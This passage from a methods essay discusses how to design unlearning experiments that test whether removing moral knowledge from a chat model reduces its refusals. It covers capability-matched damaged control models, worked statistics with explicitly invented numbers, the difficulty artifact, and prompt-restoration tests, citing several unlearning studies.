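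*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes the same comparison after retraining on a random tenth of the forget set. For moral knowledge, researchers could retrain the model on a few moral examples and test it on acts that the examples don't mention. A reference model without moral knowledge would be hard to build, but they could compare how fast the model relearns ordinary morality with how fast it learns an invented code of conduct from the same number of examples. If it relearns ordinary morality much faster, some moral knowledge probably survived. This is only suggestive, since knowing about pain and intentions would make ordinary morality easier to learn even if no moral knowledge survived.

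A very low ES can also be a sign of damage. When Chen and colleagues unlearned a tenth of the authors by gradient ascent, ES fell to 0.033, but the model's utility score fell to zero. Its ES was lower than that of a model that never saw the facts because it could no longer give useful answers to anything.

### Damaging other copies

The comparison models should start as copies of the same chat model. Researchers can damage them by adding noise, deleting random weights, or unlearning geology or chess advice with the method they used to remove moral knowledge. Each kind of damage needs several strengths, so that some copies end up about as competent as the model without moral knowledge. It also needs several runs, because the results vary by chance. Wybitul and colleagues ran each of their unlearning settings with five random seeds.

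A capability-matched control needs to lose as much accuracy as the unlearned model, and changing its weights by the same amount does not ensure this. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B, moving them about 91% as far as one of their unlearning methods had. The noise lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 74.0%, less than half the drop from unlearning, which lowered it to 66.8%. To match the two, a researcher would add more noise until accuracy had fallen equally far.

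The damaged copies should also keep most of their moral knowledge, which noise could easily harm. A copy that can no longer tell right from wrong can't show how a damaged model with moral knowledge behaves. Researchers should give every copy the same moral questions and discard any kind of damage that greatly lowers the scores.

### Matching in the format of the behavior test

Researchers should match fluency, comprehension and instruction following separately, as parts of general competence, and measure them in the format of the refusal test, with a user's request and a full written reply. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how much the format can matter in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*. They unlearned some categories of mathematics problems in models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. An update could make the written solution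 less likely and the correct final answer more likely. The model would then seem to have improved on a test that measured only the probability of the answer, even though its written reasoning had got worse.

A harmless refusal would be a good test of instruction following. The researchers could tell the model to decline any question about chess and offer to discuss another game. To obey, the model has to go through the same steps as when it refuses to help poison a dog, except that the policy comes from the prompt rather than from training. If a damaged model can't do this, its failure to refuse harmful requests is weak evidence about its values.

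Chen and colleagues offer a good example of how to make this comparison. They developed an unlearning method, forget-retain pruning, that sets to zero the weights that matter more for the forgotten facts than for the retained ones. Models unlearned this way regained less knowledge during retraining than models unlearned in other ways. But they might have regained less because they were more damaged, had forgotten more at the start, had more weights set to zero or had changed more overall. The researchers tested each possibility by holding the relevant quantity equal across methods. The table shows how much ES rose after retraining on the forgotten and retained facts, for the smaller Llama model and the largest forget set.

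| Held equal | Other method | Rise with the other method | Rise with forget-retain pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility (about 0.52) | RMU | 0.304 | 0.156 |
| ES before retraining (about 0.06) | RMU | 0.644 | 0.059 |
| Share of weights removed (5%) | Selective pruning | 0.144 | 0.043 |
| Size of the weight change (about 120) | Selective pruning | 0.144 | 0.049 |

The new method did better in every comparison, but by very different amounts. When the models had forgotten equally, the RMU model regained about 11 times as much knowledge as the new method's model. But the RMU model was also much less damaged, with a utility score of 0.577 against 0.408, and a damaged model may be worse at relearning anything. At equal utility, the RMU model regained only about twice as much, though almost 5 times as much on the smallest forget set. Damage may explain part of the larger advantage, but the two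 comparisons also used different settings.

Each of these comparisons fixes one quantity and lets the others vary. In the third row, for example, the pruned models had the same number of weights removed but utility scores of 0.499 and 0.315. A stricter test would match the models on both utility and forgetting. The study also used a single random seed. Even so, few unlearning studies show so clearly how much a result depends on which quantity is matched.

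### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Competence is the percentage of general tasks a model completes correctly. Random guessing would score 50% on the moral questions.

| Measure | Original | Moral knowledge removed | Damage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| General competence | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| Moral questions answered correctly | 88% | 54% | 80% |
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 50% | 62% |

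The damage-only model estimates B(1,0), the refusal rate of a model that has its moral knowledge but has suffered equal damage. The drop in refusals then splits as follows:

90 − 50 = (90 − 62) + (62 − 50) = 28 + 12

Damage alone produces 28 of the 40 points, leaving an excess of 12. A before-and-after comparison would have made all 40 points look like the effect of the removal, more than three times its actual effect.

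With 200 harmful requests per model, the standard error of the excess is

√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200) ≈ 0.049

The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 22 points, which excludes zero but is compatible with both a trivial effect and one that accounts for half the drop. The experiment was also rather small, since it would need about 265 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 12 points.

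Giving both models the same requests can narrow the interval. Suppose the damage-only model refused 28 requests that the other model didn't, and the other model refused 4 that the damage-only model didn't. The difference is still 24 out of 200, or 12 points, but the interval narrows to about 7 to 17 points. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of paired test. In their main result, which covered 150 target problems, the unlearned model failed 8 that it had solved before and solved no new ones. The drop was only 5 points, but a split of 8 to 0 would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008).

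These intervals assume that the two models are equally competent, and even a small mismatch matters. As competence falls from 70 to 58, damage lowers the refusal rate by 28 points, about 2.3 points for each point of competence. Zhou and colleagues allowed their two starting models to differ by up to 3 points on grade-school mathematics, though the actual gap was 1.2. In this example, a 3-point gap would change the expected refusal rate by 7 points, more than half of the excess.

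Even if both models score 58, the scores are uncertain. If each comes from 1,000 tasks and the models fail on unrelated tasks, the standard error of the difference in competence is about 2.2 points. Including this uncertainty widens the original interval to about −2 to 26, which no longer excludes zero. The competence test should therefore be much larger than the refusal test, and both models should take the same version.

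### When refusing is the harder task

Many experiments compare the fall in refusals with the fall in competence. In the example, competence fell by 17% of its original value and refusals by 44%. This difference doesn't establish that the removal specifically affected refusals, because refusing may be the harder task, and general damage can reduce success more on harder tasks. I call this the difficulty artifact. Suppose that each step of any task succeeds 99% of the time, and damage lowers this to 97%. Success at a 5-step task falls from 95% to 86%, but success at a 20-step task falls from 82% to 54%.

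Zhou and colleagues' results may contain a real case of the difficulty artifact. Their model originally solved 73% of grade-school problems and 39% of harder problems from categories they wanted to preserve. After they unlearned other categories of the harder problems, the model lost 9% of its original score on the grade-school problems and 27% on the harder ones it was supposed to keep. The difficulty artifact would produce this pattern, but entanglement could too, because the preserved hard problems resembled the forgotten ones more than the grade-school problems did. When the researchers raised the learning rate by 40%, both scores fell to near zero, so the steps between levels of damage may have to be quite small.

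Capability matching deals with much of the artifact because it compares refusals with refusals. The damage-only model also finds refusing harder than the competence test, and its rate of 62% already includes the cost. A series of damaged models shows this more clearly than a single pair. Here is how the invented example might continue:

| General competence | Refusals, damage only | Refusals, moral knowledge removed |
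|---|---|---|
| 70 (original) | 90% | 90% |
| 66 | 84% | 74% |
| 62 | 75% | 60% |
| 58 | 62% | 50% |
| 52 | 38% | 36% |

By competence 66, a gap of 10 points has opened between the two columns, while damage alone accounts for a drop of only 6. The columns would match at every level of competence if the artifact explained everything. By competence 52 the gap has almost disappeared, perhaps because both models are now too damaged to refuse reliably. An experimenter who tested only the strongest removal would wrongly conclude that moral knowledge made no difference.

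Neuropsychologists have debated this problem for decades. Tim Shallice and others relied on double dissociations to address it, because if one patient fails only the first task and another fails only the second, neither task can simply be the harder one. Chatham and Badre (2014), in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, cite a ranking by John Dunn and Kim Kirsner, among others, in which a single dissociation is the weakest evidence for separate processes and a crossover double dissociation is the strongest.

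Chatham and Badre argue, however, that a single process could still produce the crossover. They discuss a brain-imaging study in which one region responded more when the order of a person's goals was ambiguous, and another responded more when the person had to search further ahead. The researchers concluded that planning has separate components. But perhaps both regions responded only to the number of moves to look ahead, one most strongly when the number was small and the other when it was large.

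The same worry applies to a double dissociation between refusing and following formatting instructions, because both removals might only change how readily the model obeys the user. A more obedient model would refuse less and follow formatting instructions at least as well, while a less obedient one would still refuse but follow formatting instructions less well. General damage would still be a poor explanation, but we would have no reason to think that taking away moral knowledge was what stopped the refusals.

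Chatham and Badre's remedy is to vary both factors independently in a factorial design. Here, the researchers would also apply both removals to one model. If the removals act on separate abilities, that model should fail at both tasks. If they push obedience in opposite directions, their effects should partly cancel, leaving performance on both tasks closer to normal.

They also recommend testing many levels of a factor. With only three evenly spaced levels, the middle result doesn't affect the slope of a fitted straight line, so a significant slope doesn't show that the effect is gradual. Researchers should test at least five levels of damage and plot refusals against competence, since a single slope would miss a gap that opens early and then closes.

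### Restoring the knowledge in the prompt

An excess of 12 points shows that losing moral knowledge reduced refusals beyond the effect of equal damage. This excess could come from lost recognition or lost motivation. To tell which, researchers can put the missing knowledge in the prompt, for example "Poisoning a dog makes it suffer and wrongs its owner." The statement should not tell the model to refuse. Both models should receive it, since it might also increase refusals in a model that never lost its moral knowledge.

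Two invented outcomes show how to read the result:

| Model | Refusals without the statement | With it, outcome A | With it, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge removed | 50% | 61% | 52% |
| Damage only | 62% | 64% | 64% |

In outcome A, the statement raises refusals by 11 points in the first model and 2 in the second. The 9-point difference is most of the original excess. The first model still tends to refuse requests that it recognizes as wrong, so it had mainly lost the ability to recognize them. In outcome B, refusals rise by 2 points in both models, and the excess remains. The first model has the information but doesn't act on it, as we would expect if it had lost the motivation.

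Outcome B supports lost motivation only if the model can use the moral statement. The researchers should ask it separately whether poisoning the dog would be wrong, and check that it can refuse when the prompt contains an explicit rule against harming animals. If it passes both tests but still helps with the poisoning when given only the moral statement, neither ignorance nor inability to refuse is a good explanation.

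Alternatively, refusals may depend on an internal signal that a sentence in the prompt cannot restore, such as the narrow harm signal in OLMo-3. Losing that signal would be a kind of lost recognition, even if the model still answered moral questions correctly.

In Outcome A, the model may instead be refusing because the prompt sounds disapproving. A control statement such as "Dog poison is expensive and smells awful" would help test this. If the control restores refusals equally well, the moral information was probably not responsible.

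The restoration test needs more data than the first comparison because it measures a difference between two changes. Without pairing, it would need about 920 requests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point difference in outcome A. With 200 requests, an experimenter could easily mistake lost recognition for lost motivation.

### Problems with matching

The most basic objection to this design is that it matches models on something the removal has changed. Some comprehension questions, such as why a character in a story feels guilty, require moral knowledge. Suppose these account for 4 of the 12 points of competence lost in the example. Only 8 points would then be general damage, so the right comparison would be a damage-only model that scores 62, which refuses 75% of harmful requests. The excess would be 25 points instead of 12.

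The best reply is to choose, before the experiment, competence tasks that don't need moral knowledge. MMLU, for instance, includes questions on moral disputes and moral scenarios, which researchers should leave out. If some overlap remains, it makes the excess look too small, so it can't explain a positive result. But if the tasks miss an ability that refusing depends on, the damage-only model may be too lightly damaged, which would make the excess look too large. The harmless chess refusal is meant to catch this second error.

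Models with equal scores can also be damaged in different ways. One model might reach 58 by losing arithmetic and another by losing track of long instructions, and only the second loss would affect refusals much. It helps to match each part of competence separately and to use several kinds of damage. Suppose that five kinds, all at competence 58, give refusal rates of 55%, 59%, 62%, 65% and 69%. The average is still 62%, but with only five models, the 95% range for another damaged model would be about 46% to 78%, so a single model with a rate of 50% would not stand out.

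Researchers can address this by also repeating the targeted removal with different methods and forget sets. If five such models averaged 50% and varied as much as the damage-only models, the interval for the difference would be about 4 to 20 points. One unusual kind of damage would then be unlikely to explain the excess.

Researchers can also look for evidence from interventions that don't cause the same damage. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) does this while studying how one model can pick up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Editing the output weights for the trait's token also weakened that token in general, so the edit could not show why the trait stopped spreading. The study therefore left those weights alone and excluded related tokens from the training target. Excluding the 100 most closely related tokens cut the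 spread of the trait from 0.49 to 0.03, while excluding 100 random tokens of similar frequency left it at 0.49. This was a single run, but weakening of the trait's own token can't explain the result. For refusals, swapping activations between matched requests could provide similar evidence, since it leaves the model's parameters and moral knowledge in place.

Researchers can also match on too many abilities. For example, they might require the damage-only models to have lost as much social understanding as the model without moral knowledge. But moral knowledge may produce refusals partly through social understanding. If so, matching on it removes some of the effect the experiment is meant to detect. Liga and colleagues' results suggest that matching on judgments of prudence and etiquette could cause the same problem, since those judgments relied on the same attention heads as moral judgments.

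It is best to report two comparisons. The first matches the models only on fluency, comprehension and instruction following, and the second also matches them on social understanding and nonmoral evaluation. Suppose the model with moral knowledge removed refuses 50% of harmful requests, while the damage-only models refuse 62% in the first comparison and 57% in the second. The gap then falls from 12 points to 7. The 5-point difference is associated with abilities that moral knowledge shares with other kinds of understanding, and the experiment can't determine whether to count it as moral. So even if the gap disappeared in the second comparison, that would not show that moral knowledge is irrelevant.

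Training the model on ordinary text until its competence returns to 70 can also bring back the removed knowledge, so repairing it is riskier than damaging other models to match it, even if it seems simpler. After gradient ascent had reduced a model's utility to zero, Chen and colleagues trained it for one pass on the retained facts alone. Utility recovered fully, to 0.596, but extraction strength also rose from 0.033 to 0.392, although the training data contained none of the forgotten facts. If refusals returned after such a repair, we wouldn't know whether the restored competence or the restored knowledge was responsible.

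The design therefore lowers the competence of the control models instead of raising that of the target model. Researchers who do use recovery training need to repeat the whole manipulation check afterward, including the relearning test. When Chen and colleagues trained a larger Llama model on retained facts after unlearning with RMU, its extraction strength reached only 0.058, slightly below the reference model's 0.064, so by that measure the facts were still gone. But when they trained the same unlearned model for one pass on the forgotten and retained facts together, its extraction strength rose to 0.810, while the reference model reached 0.075.
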